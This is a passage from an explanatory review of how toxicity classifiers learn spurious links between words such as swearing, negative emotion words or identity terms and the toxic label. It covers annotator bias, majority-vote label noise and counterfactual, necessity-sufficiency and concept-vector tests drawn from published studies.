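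But some words are real evidence for the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* illustrates this with the sentence "the pizza was amazing", written by reviewers who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Other reviewers might also dislike pizza, but they would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. In toxicity data, "football" is like "pizza" and "idiot" is like "amazing". Both words correlate with the label, so statistics alone can't distinguish them. That requires knowing what the words mean and what the task is.

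Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that removing every word correlation would not work. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each single word occurs equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing every combination of words as well would leave nothing to learn. They also defend giving words a default meaning, because readers often lack context and have to assume the most likely one. "Idiot" on its own, for example, is most likely an insult.

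Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" helps a system whose only job is to classify film reviews accurately. A toxicity classifier has a similarly practical job, so banning every word correlation is too strict for it. Their point about selection still applies, because it doesn't depend on the ban. If 5% of football tweets are abusive, and a search finds all of those but misses 95% of the harmless ones, about half of the football tweets in the dataset will be abusive. A classifier trained on that dataset will then have to classify football tweets of which only 5% are abusive.

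### Emotion words

Zhou and colleagues don't report correlations for emotion words such as "afraid" or "grieving". Among Ramponi and Tonelli's top ten authentic items unrelated to identity, "hate" is the only word for a feeling. Words for fear or grief could still have weaker links to the toxic label, since the list includes only the strongest predictors.

*To BAN or not to BAN* (2020) comes closer to a measurement, with emotion scores for about 5,000 of the Davidson tweets. Each tweet was scored by averaging the scores of its words on four scales: joy to sadness, calmness to anger, pleasantness to disgust, and eagerness to fear. The scores were distributed similarly in hate speech and in the other tweets. This is weak evidence that emotion words have little connection with the label, because 82% of the Davidson tweets that are not hate speech are offensive, by the class counts in *AngryBERT*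 (2021). The result therefore mainly compares two kinds of hostile tweet and doesn't show how either differs from harmless ones.

*Grounding Toxicity in Real-World Events across Languages* (2024) compares whole conversations about news events. The Dutch conversations were more toxic than those in other languages but, apart from sadness, did not contain correspondingly more negative emotion. Toxicity and negative emotion therefore do not always rise together across communities, but the comparison does not measure how often comments containing "afraid" have the toxic label.

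Researchers could measure that directly by counting emotion words in the Founta tweets, leaving out tweets that also contain a swear word or slur. They would need to report the share of tweets with emotion words that are toxic as well as the correlation, which can be small when the words are rare. If emotion words occurred in 1% of tweets and half of those were toxic, compared with 37% overall, the correlation would be only 0.03.

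## How do annotators' disagreements and errors strengthen the link?

If raters tend to mark harmless comments as toxic because of a swear word, that word becomes correlated with the toxic label even if the comments were sampled at random. This may partly explain why swear words correlate so strongly with the label in the Founta tweets.

### How a comment gets its label

A rater usually sees a short comment without the surrounding discussion and picks an answer from a short scale. Jigsaw had about 5,000 crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) rate the roughly 160,000 Wikipedia comments in the Kaggle competition, according to Perspective API's website. Dataset builders then combine the answers for each comment, either by majority vote or by taking the share of raters who called it toxic.

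The wording of the rating question can tie profanity to the toxic label even if every rater follows the instructions. As Hartmann and colleagues noted, Jigsaw's raters could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, whereas the public definition also requires that it be likely to make someone leave the discussion. A rater who considers all swearing rude can therefore correctly mark "Holy shit, what a goal!" as toxic. Under the public definition, the same rater would have to call it harmless, because hardly anyone would leave a football forum over it.

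The condition about leaving is difficult to apply because raters must predict how strangers will behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so some readers apparently stay for comments that drive others away.

People also differ in what they mean by "toxic". For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic. Without prompting, about 60% of the 79 people whose answers they analysed mentioned insults, a third mentioned attacks on identity groups and 19% mentioned profanity.

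Better instructions may help. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) told raters that a healthy conversation can include vulgarity. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) relabelled two datasets with instructions that prescribe how to treat casual and non-mainstream language instead of asking for the rater's own view. Agreement between people and language models was higher than with the original instructions. But agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since raters may all be applying the same bad rule.

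### Who marks swearing as toxic

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether raters' attitudes affect how they judge swearing. In the study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts for offensiveness and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts contained vulgar words but attacked no real person, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". Five others expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. The table gives the correlation between each attitude and the offensiveness ratings.

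| Rater's attitude | Vulgar posts | Prejudiced posts |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 0.25 | -0.21 |
| Conservative politics | 0.17 | -0.37 |
| Belief that there is one correct English | 0.11 | -0.15 |
| Racist beliefs | not significant | -0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | not significant | 0.45 |

Raters with traditional values found the swearing more offensive and the prejudice less offensive. The correlations for swearing are small, with traditional values accounting for only about 6% of the variation in those ratings. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in ratings of prejudice.

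In a second study by Sap and colleagues, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters gave higher offensiveness ratings to posts in African American English.

Kumar and colleagues ran a much larger survey. They had 17,280 people in the United States rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and they gave identical ratings to only 15% of them. With other traits held constant, the odds that a participant rated a comment as at least moderately toxic were:

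- 1.84 times as high if religion was very important to the participant as if it was not important;
- 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others;
- 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic comments themselves;
- 0.78 times as high for people who had seen toxic comments online before.

Religious participants were also more likely to give profanity as a reason, with odds at least 1.6 times those of participants who considered religion unimportant. Conservatives and liberals hardly differed overall. This is compatible with the results of Sap and colleagues, because greater strictness about swearing and greater leniency about prejudice could cancel out over a mixed set of comments.

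*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, which gave 382,500 sets of ratings. On average, the groups gave very similar ratings. The control group's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ group's and did not differ significantly from the African American group's.

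The averages hide disagreements in both directions. For about 12% of comments, the control group's mean rating differed from the LGBTQ group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with 49% of comments with equal means. When the groups rated whether a comment contained profanity, only 0.8% of comments had a one-point gap. Raters can therefore agree on whether a comment contains profanity and still disagree about whether it is toxic.

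The choice of raters also affects the classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate model on each group's ratings and tested all three on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. The AUC was 0.79 with the LGBTQ group's ratings, 0.75 with the control group's and 0.71 with the African American group's. The order was reversed on Civil Comments.

### Disagreement and error

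Disagreement is legitimate when the text and the definition allow more than one answer, and a label is an error when they allow only one and the rater chooses another. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*. They had students relabel 1,983 of the Wikipedia comments from the Kaggle competition, with five raters for most comments. Then they read 60 comments that three students had called toxic and two had not.

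They found subjective elements in 46 of the 60 comments, mostly borderline insults. In 12, the hostility was aimed at something other than a person, such as someone's edits to an article, which readers tend to take less seriously. Seven comments were clearly toxic and four clearly harmless, so some raters were wrong in about one case in five. The majority wrongly rated the four harmless comments toxic. Missing context contributed to only four of the disagreements.

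Jigsaw's original labels contain errors too. Pachinger and colleagues found 155 comments that Jigsaw's raters had labelled toxic but the students had found neither toxic nor vulgar. They checked 50 of these and judged 14 to be genuinely harmless. Most of the others were borderline, contained vulgar language or were toxic under a broader definition. The researchers had chosen mild cases, so errors are probably rarer in the full dataset. They don't report which words the 14 comments contained, so it's unclear whether these errors strengthen the link between negative emotion words and toxicity.

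### Random and systematic errors

Errors in labels are called label noise. The noise is random if raters are equally likely to mislabel any comment, and systematic if their mistakes depend on features of the text, such as a particular word. Random noise weakens the link between a word and the label, whereas systematic noise can strengthen it.

The invented training set in which "miserable" multiplies the odds of toxicity by 6 can illustrate the effect of two kinds of rater error. In the first case, raters mislabel a random 10% of all comments. In the second, they mark 30% of the harmless comments containing "miserable" as toxic and make no other mistakes.

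| Labels | Toxic to harmless, comments with "miserable" | Toxic to harmless, all comments | The word multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60 to 90 | 1,000 to 9,000 | 6 |
| 10% wrong at random | 63 to 87 | 1,800 to 8,200 | 3.3 |
| 30% of harmless "miserable" comments wrong | 87 to 63 | 1,027 to 8,973 | 12 |

The random errors affect 1,000 labels and nearly halve the word's influence. The systematic errors affect only 27 labels and double it.

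Dataset builders use several raters per comment to reduce errors. This works well for random mistakes, because two raters out of three seldom make the same one by chance, but poorly for mistakes that many raters share. Suppose that each of three raters independently marks a harmless comment as toxic with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two raters or all three are wrong, which has the probability

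3p²(1 − p) + p³

Let p be 0.05 for plain comments and 0.4 for comments with swear words, except in the last row of the table, where the 0.4 becomes 0.6. All three values are invented.

| Harmless comments | Wrong label, one rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, p = 0.05 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Swearing, p = 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Swearing, p = 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% |

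If p is 0.4, voting makes the labels more accurate for both kinds of comment, but it reduces errors on the plain ones by a much larger proportion. With a single rater, swearing multiplies the odds that a harmless comment is labeled toxic by about 13. The factor rises to about 74 with three raters and about 400 with five. A majority vote can therefore reduce errors and still make the swear word a stronger predictor of the label. If p is above one half, voting also makes the labels less accurate, and more so as raters are added.

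The formula assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If nearly all raters instead mislabel the same 40% of comments that contain swearing, about 40% of those comments will get the wrong label however many people vote.

The mistake occurs in real data. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) lists examples from the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from the social network Gab. Two thirds of the raters marked the post "At this point, nobody gives a shit!" as hate speech, so that became its label, although it attacks no group.

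Testing on held-out comments from the same dataset can't reveal such errors, because the same kind of raters labelled those comments. A classifier that flags a harmless comment that contains swearing is scored as correct whenever the raters made the same mistake.

### Raters who accept swearing

It is unclear how often raters mislabel harmless swearing. Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that crowd workers often accept it. They compared their participants' ratings with Perspective's scores and counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". By this standard, only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher were toxic. Among comments scored between 0.8 and 0.9, the share was 37%, even though Talk's default threshold is 0.8.

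The cutoff explains part of the gap, since a comment with a median rating of "slightly toxic" counted as harmless. Kumar and colleagues also included extra comments from the score ranges where people disagree most, but this doesn't distort the comparison within a single range.

They then read 100 of the comments that Perspective had overrated most compared with the participants. In 82 of them, the reason was profanity that the participants did not find toxic. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although all five raters found it not at all toxic. In another six comments, such as "Song sucks", Perspective and the participants differed in their sensitivity to negativity. In four, a negative word served only as emphasis, as in "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing".

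These participants did not produce Perspective's training labels. The high scores for swearing may come from stricter raters, the looser instructions or the way Jigsaw collected comments, and the survey can't separate these causes. The 82 comments also don't give an error rate for raters, because Kumar and colleagues picked the comments on which Perspective and the participants differed most, which favours comments whose swearing the participants accepted.

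### What a single label hides

A majority vote gives a comment the same label whether the raters split two to one or all agreed. Davani and colleagues point out that it can also make labels inconsistent. If different raters see two posts with the same phrase, one post may be labeled hate speech and the other not, even though each rater is consistent.

Soft labels, such as the shares of raters used to train Perspective, preserve disagreement among raters. VentureBeat reported that Jigsaw later released the individual ratings for Civil Comments too. In the invented example, the average soft label is 0.4 for harmless swearing comments and 0.05 for plain ones. Swearing then multiplies the odds by 13, instead of the 74 produced by the vote. But soft labels keep the raters' shared bias, so a model trained on them would still learn to rate harmless comments as more toxic when they contain swearing.

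Davani and colleagues instead trained a model to predict each rater's answers. They used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 raters labelled 27,665 posts, with at least three raters per post. Their neural network has shared layers that process the text and a separate output layer for each rater, which learns only from the posts that rater labelled. For a new post, the network predicts all 18 answers and takes the majority. They compared it with an ordinary model trained on majority labels and scored both against those labels.

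| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| Trained on each rater's labels | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The two models gave different answers for 1,945 posts. About 1,130 of these were harmless posts that only the ordinary model flagged, and most of them contained slurs, names of social groups or similar words. About 430 were hateful posts that only the ordinary model caught. Predicting each rater separately prevented many false alarms on posts with such words, but it also missed more hate speech. Raising the ordinary model's threshold would have a similar effect, so this is weak evidence that the method makes a classifier less dependent on particular words.

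Davani and colleagues also measured how much the predicted answers varied for each post, on a scale from 0 to 0.25. The average was 0.20 for harmless posts that the model wrongly flagged and 0.04 for those it correctly left alone, so a website could send posts with high variation to a moderator.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, argues that majority voting discards minority views and typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping raters who tend to agree and modelling each group's perspective.

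Giving more weight to a minority of raters doesn't necessarily weaken the link with swearing, however. Pachinger and colleagues wanted their combined labels to respect people who find a comment toxic when most others do not. With five raters, they label a comment toxic if at least three call it toxic, label it harmless if at most one does, and discard it if two do. If each rater has a 0.4 chance of calling a harmless swearing comment toxic, this rule discards 35% of such comments and labels 49% of the rest toxic. A simple majority vote would mislabel 32% of all such comments. The rule gives extra weight to raters who notice abuse that others miss, but it gives the same weight to raters who object to any swearing.

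### Negative emotion

Much less is known about how raters react to negative emotion. Sap and colleagues chose posts that differed in vulgarity, dialect and prejudice, not in the feelings they expressed. The post about mosquito bites describes pain, but it also contains a swear word, so we can't tell from its ratings whether the pain or the swear word offended people. "Song sucks" contains no swear word, but it is a judgement of a song and doesn't name a feeling.

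The most suggestive example comes from Goyal and colleagues: "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called it toxic, and none of the five LGBTQ raters did. The control raters may have reacted to the identity term "gay" rather than to "fear". Goyal and colleagues also chose the comment from the 100 on which the two groups differed most. With only five raters per group and 25,500 comments, a few such splits could occur by chance.

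People often disagree about which emotion a comment expresses. *Beyond Majority Voting* cites a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled with emotions. It cites 0.46 for the hate speech dataset HateXplain. Disagreement about emotions doesn't mean that people mistake those emotions for toxicity.

Even a slight tendency among raters to mistake negative emotion for toxicity would affect the labels. If each rater wrongly marked 10% of harmless comments about fear or grief as toxic, but only 5% of other harmless comments, a majority vote of three independent raters would mislabel 2.8% of the first group and 0.7% of the second. The vote would turn a twofold difference in individual error rates into about a fourfold difference in label error rates.

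## How can a test show that a classifier reacts to the word and not to the harm?

Accuracy on held-out comments can't show whether a classifier relies on a word, because those comments have the same word patterns and labelling mistakes as the training data.

A classifier can also have high accuracy and still treat groups differently. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models as hate speech classifiers on HateCheck. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%. Yet for 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates, one model's classification depended on which of seven groups the sentence named. For the most consistent model, the share was 0.9%.

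Looking at errors word by word helps only partly. A developer can compare the false positive rate for harmless comments containing "miserable" with the rate for other harmless comments, but the two sets differ in more than that word. Comments with "miserable" may also mention death or address someone as "you" more often, and either could raise the score.

In Wang and Song's results, for example, the models seemed to flag harmless texts about some groups more often than harmless texts about others. Most of that gap disappeared when Wang and Song compared only sentences that HateCheck contains for every group. The gap came largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

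A counterfactual test avoids the problem by comparing a model's scores on two texts that differ in one chosen way. Speer's greetings from "Emily" and "Shaniqua" are a simple example.

### A grid of valence and harm

To test for a valence shortcut, we need texts in which valence and harm vary separately. These four invented sentences are an example:

| | Negative word | Positive word |
|---|---|---|
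| Harmless | It is sad when the women say goodbye. | It is sweet when the women say goodbye. |
| Harmful | It is sad when the women try to think. | It is sweet when the women try to think. |

The sentences in each row differ only in the valence of one word, and those in each column differ only in their ending. All four mention women, so the identity term can't explain a difference between them. The next table gives invented scores for three classifiers.

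| Sentence | Reacts to harm only | Reacts to valence only | Reacts to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, negative | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, positive | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmful, negative | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Harmful, positive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A classifier with a valence shortcut scores the two harmless sentences differently. The gap is 0 for the first classifier, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The harmful sentences can show the opposite mistake, a low score for abuse in pleasant words, because both remain demeaning after the swap.

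The third classifier is the most realistic, and its shortcut is the easiest to miss. Valence strongly affects its scores, but with a threshold of 0.55 it still gets all four sentences right.

A gap between the scores for "sad" and "sweet" could arise because "sad" raises the score or because "sweet" lowers it. Adding a neutral version, such as "It is normal when the women say goodbye", helps distinguish these explanations. A single grid is also weak evidence, since "sad" can mean "pathetic" as well as "unhappy". A proper test needs many words and sentences, with separate grids for emotion words, evaluative words and profanity.

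Swapping the word shows whether the score depends on it, while keeping the word and changing the rest of the sentence shows whether the word alone is enough to produce a high score. Joshi and colleagues warn that the second comparison is harder to interpret because the new context introduces new features. For instance, a classifier might give "It is sweet when the women try to think" a low score because it fails to recognise the sexism, not because it reacts to "sweet".

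Joshi and colleagues give an example from models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer yes when the sentences share many words. The same model was right 56.2% of the time on one set of sentence pairs that share many words but for which the answer is no, and 93.6% of the time on another such set. The apparent size of a shortcut can therefore depend heavily on how researchers build the test. Joshi and colleagues did not use toxicity data.

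### Swapping words in comments

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned word swapping into a measure. They replaced identity terms in comments with other terms from a list of 50. Let f(x) be the score of comment x, and Φ(x) the set of its altered versions. A classifier has counterfactual token fairness if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every x′ in Φ(x)

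where ε is the largest difference that the tester will accept. The counterfactual token fairness gap of a comment is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over its altered versions, and the gap of a dataset is the average over its comments.

They tried this on toxicity, with a neural network trained on the Wikipedia comments from the Kaggle competition. It gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. With other terms in place of "gay", the scores were 0.46 for "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish", 0.04 for "Christian" and 0.02 for "straight". Over these five versions, the gap for the sentence with "gay" is

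(0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.78

The same calculation gives 0.42 for the sentence with "straight", although its score of 0.02 is reasonable. The gap shows that the score depends on the term, but not which of the two scores is wrong. A test for a valence shortcut works better if it keeps the sign and computes f(negative version) − f(neutral version) on harmless texts.

On short harmless comments from another forum, the network's average gap was 0.14. On short toxic comments it was 0.24, but part of that gap may be justified, because the two texts in a pair don't always deserve the same label. "That's so gay" is arguably toxic, since people use "gay" as an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

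The researchers therefore concentrated on harmless comments, reasoning that changing the group named in one seldom makes it toxic. There are exceptions, such as changing "black power" to "white power". When they trained a model to score every comment and its altered version alike, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original network had caught. One of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric, meaning that changing the group would change whether the comment was toxic.

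Valence swaps are probably asymmetric more often than identity swaps, which is another reason to rely mainly on harmless texts.

### Letting a language model rewrite the comment

Replacing words from a list can produce nonsense or leave indirect references in place. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) instead used LaMDA, a Google language model, to rewrite whole comments. LaMDA received harmless comments from Civil Comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims", and produced up to 16 versions of each.

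Automatic filters removed rewrites that differed too much from the original. Three of the researchers then checked whether the best remaining rewrite was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label and had a similar meaning. They compared this method with simpler ones on 200 comments about Islam and ran the usable rewrites through Perspective.

| Method | Usable rewrites | Average change in Perspective's score |
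|---|---|---|
| Deleting words about Islam | 33% | -0.17 |
| Replacing them with Christian equivalents | 84.5% | -0.08 |
| Rewriting with the language model | 62.3% | -0.15 |

The smaller change for Christian equivalents suggests that Perspective may react to any mention of religion, as Fryer and colleagues conjecture. A test that only swaps one religion for another would miss that reaction, just as a test that only swaps "sad" for "angry" would miss a reaction to negative feelings in general.

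However, each average covers only the comments for which that method produced a usable rewrite, so the three averages come from different sets of comments. Deletion worked mainly on the easy ones. Fryer and colleagues tested references to religion, sexual orientation and transgender people, not emotion words.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency for a text's true label. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, apply the same ideas to a classifier's verdict. For a word w in a text that the classifier calls hateful, and for texts similar to it:

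- necessity = P(verdict becomes harmless after replacing w | text contains w and verdict is hateful)
- sufficiency = P(verdict becomes hateful after inserting w | text lacks w and verdict is harmless)

The word "women" in "I hate women" should be highly necessary for a hate speech verdict, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because just mentioning women is harmless.

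To estimate necessity, Balkır and colleagues hide "women", alone or with other words, have a language model fill the gaps, and measure how often the classifier's label changes. To estimate sufficiency, they keep "women", replace other words, and measure how often the label is still "hateful". They trained the language model only on harmless comments because it might otherwise complete "I ___ women" with something hateful. Even a perfect classifier would then label the sentence hateful, which would make "women" look sufficient.

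A negative word's influence can vary with its context. In one of their examples, "These women disgust me so much", "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 and a sufficiency of 0.37 for one classifier. In the same sentence about Muslims, its necessity was only 0.20. The word "Muslims" was already sufficient for the classifier to label the sentence hateful, so removing "disgust" made little difference.

The test covered six classifiers, with one for hate speech and one for abuse trained on each of three datasets. For each classifier, the table compares the average necessity of the group's name in hateful sentences with the share of hostile remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", that the classifier flagged.

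| Training data and label | Necessity of "women" | Necessity of "Muslims" | Remarks about objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.89 | 5% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.65 | 37% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.91 | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.83 | 14% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% |

The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels depended least on who the target was, and it flagged by far the most remarks about objects. This fits a valence shortcut, since the classifier reacted to hostile wording even when nobody was the target. The two results are only loosely related, though, because the classifier trained on Davidson's hate labels also had a low necessity for "women" but flagged hardly any remarks about objects.

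Measuring both properties can reveal differences that a single importance score misses. SHAP, a common method for scoring a word's importance, gave "Muslims" similar scores in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37. But the word's sufficiency was 0.82 in the Founta classifier and 0.41 in the Davidson classifier. The Founta classifier flagged 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, compared with 22% for the Davidson classifier.

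### Matching similar sentences

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, look for existing sentences that already form approximate counterfactual pairs. Their method has three main steps:

1. Train a simple classifier and select the words with the largest weights.
2. For each sentence s containing a selected word w, find the sentence s\* that lacks w but has the most similar words around the gap.
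3. Compare the labels of the two sentences, counting toxic as 1 and harmless as −1, and average the differences over all N sentences with the word:

τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (y(s) − y(s\*))

Suppose we match "you miserable little man" with "you stupid little man", and "I have been miserable since the funeral" with "I have been busy since the funeral". The labels agree within each pair, so τ is 0 and "miserable" looks spurious, even if the odds of toxicity in the dataset are 6 times higher when the word appears. If we match "you are an idiot" with "you are a teacher", the labels differ by 2, which suggests that "idiot" is genuine evidence of toxicity.

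Good matches don't always exist. Wang and Culotta therefore combined τ with measures of match quality in a second classifier, which they trained on words that people had labelled spurious or genuine. They tried it on two toxicity datasets:

| | Online comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Words labelled by people | 113 | 117 |
| AUC for separating genuine from spurious words | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| AUC after training on the other dataset's words | 0.726 | 0.744 |

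The method works moderately well but makes mistakes, such as ranking "parasites" among the words most likely to be spurious. Removing spurious words from the original classifier raised its accuracy on harmless sentences containing such words by up to 20 percentage points for comments and 30 for tweets.

Matching compares labels, not scores on edited texts, so a swear word will look like genuine evidence of toxicity if raters mark harmless swearing as toxic. Wang and Culotta mention "unhappy" as a word that is negative but not toxic, but they don't report separate results for emotion words.

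### Searching for shortcuts automatically

All these methods need people to choose or label some words first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program. One program checks whether a text contains derogatory terms such as "idiot" or "stupid". The method then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data.

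For each remaining pattern, UNMASK first checks whether the trained classifier predicts the associated label too often when a text has the pattern but a different correct label. A language model then edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The measured effect is

Δp = average of [p(edited text) − p(original text)]

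where p is the classifier's probability for the associated label. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern if Δp is below −0.03 and statistically significant.

On Civil Comments, 1,695 proposed patterns were narrowed down to ten, and both classifiers tested relied on all ten. For one classifier, removing derogatory terms lowered the probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. Removing any of the seven patterns about social groups, racism or sexism lowered it by 43 to 52 points. Removing frequent use of "you" lowered it by 40 points, and removing interjections lowered it by 24.

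These figures probably overstate the effect of each pattern, because the edits usually removed several at once. Removing interjections alone had no significant effect on that classifier. The figure for derogatory terms is especially hard to interpret, since "idiot" is often what makes a comment toxic. A reviewer found that the original label was still correct for 49 of 50 edited comments, but a comment can become much milder and still be toxic.

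None of the ten patterns concerns emotion words, but this is weak evidence that classifiers ignore them, because the search keeps only the patterns that rank highest for strength, coverage and precision.

The editing step matters because a word can be associated with a label yet have little effect on the classifier. In a test on film reviews, words such as "terrible" were strongly associated with negative reviews. But when Ravuru and Srivastava removed these words while keeping the reviews negative, the classifier's probabilities changed by less than one percentage point on average. None of the 13 patterns they tested qualified as a shortcut.

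### Limits of the tests

Short templates give researchers control but don't resemble real comments, and small changes in wording can alter the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded five of Jigsaw's toxicity templates in 43 ways, such as changing "is a" to "can be described as a". They measured how far each identity term's false positive rate was from the overall rate and added up the differences. The rewording reduced this total by 25% but raised the corresponding total for missed toxic sentences by 127%.

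Templates can also miss a bias completely. In an experiment on gender bias in a language model, *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) reports that indirect templates detected bias but direct ones did not. A valence grid therefore needs both several phrasings of each sentence and real comments.

Changing one word in a longer comment can make it contradict something said later. If "I am grieving for my father" becomes "I am celebrating my father", the rest of the comment may no longer make sense. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that researchers had validated earlier swapping methods on short texts or texts with one identity term.

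That swap changes more than valence. It also removes a reference to death, replaces a word with a more common one, and may change how intense the feeling is. Any of these changes could explain a lower score. Testers can reduce the problem by using several negative and neutral words of similar frequency and intensity, and by checking whether the score difference persists when the topic stays the same.

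A large change in score also may not affect what happens to a comment. Fryer and colleagues note that if a website removes comments above a threshold, only changes near that threshold affect users. With a threshold of 0.8, a comment whose score rises from 0.30 to 0.45 stays up, while one whose score rises from 0.79 to 0.81 is removed. Testers should therefore report the share of harmless pairs in which only the negative version exceeds the threshold, along with the average change in score.

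## Do classifiers react to negative words that harm no one?

Two experiments come closest to testing this. In one, researchers added sentences with negative adjectives to tweets and measured how the scores from Unitary's model changed. In the other, researchers put words from American news programmes into harmless sentences and scored the sentences with Perspective. Negative words raised the scores in both experiments, but most of these words are used to judge people or report violence, and few are names for feelings such as grief or fear.

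### Adjectives after "They are"

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi et al.) examined the "unbiased" Detoxify model, which Unitary built by training RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, on Civil Comments. Besides toxicity, it scores insults, threats, obscenity, attacks on identity groups and sexually explicit text.

The researchers used a lexicon of 20,000 English words that people had rated for valence. They rescaled the ratings to run from -1 to 1 and divided them into five levels, from very negative (-0.75 or lower) to very positive (0.75 or higher). For each level, they picked the 100 most common adjectives that can describe people and put each into the sentence "They are ___."

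The model gave "I saw these people." a toxicity score of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raised the score to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." left it at 0.01. To test whether this holds for other words and contexts, the researchers added their sentences to random tweets. For comparison, they also added sentences with a swear word in place of the adjective, and unrelated tweets.

| Added text | Average change in toxicity score | Concept score for toxicity |
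|---|---|---|
| "They are" + very negative adjective | +0.22 | 0.87 |
| "They are" + negative adjective | +0.12 | 0.47 |
| "They are" + neutral adjective | +0.01 | 0 |
| "They are" + positive adjective | 0 | 0 |
| "They are" + very positive adjective | -0.01 | 0 |
| "They are" + swear word | +0.27 | 0.88 |
| Unrelated tweet | +0.03 | 0 |

Very negative adjectives raised the score almost as much as swear words did. Neutral and positive adjectives had almost no effect, so the words "They are" can't explain the rise.

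The concept scores come from a method based on concept activation vectors. It tests whether a network has an internal direction for an idea, such as "very negative", and whether moving in that direction raises the toxicity score. It works as follows:

1. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and calculates the toxicity score from that list.
2. The researchers draw 50 of the 100 sentences for one valence level at random and average their representations r₁ to r₅₀. The average is the concept activation vector v.
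3. They take a random tweet x and calculate how its toxicity score would change if its representation moved a tiny step in the direction of v.
4. They repeat step 3 for 1,000 random tweets. The concept score is the share of tweets for which the step raises the toxicity score.
5. They repeat the whole procedure with 100 random draws of sentences and report the average concept score and its standard deviation.

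In symbols, with h for the function that turns a representation into a toxicity score (before the network squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1):

v = (1/50) Σ rⱼ

S(x) = ∇h(rₓ) · v

concept score = share of tweets with S(x) > 0

The gradient ∇h gives how fast the toxicity score changes with each number in the representation, so S(x) is positive if the step towards v raises the score. For the very negative adjectives, the step raised the score for 87% of tweets on average.

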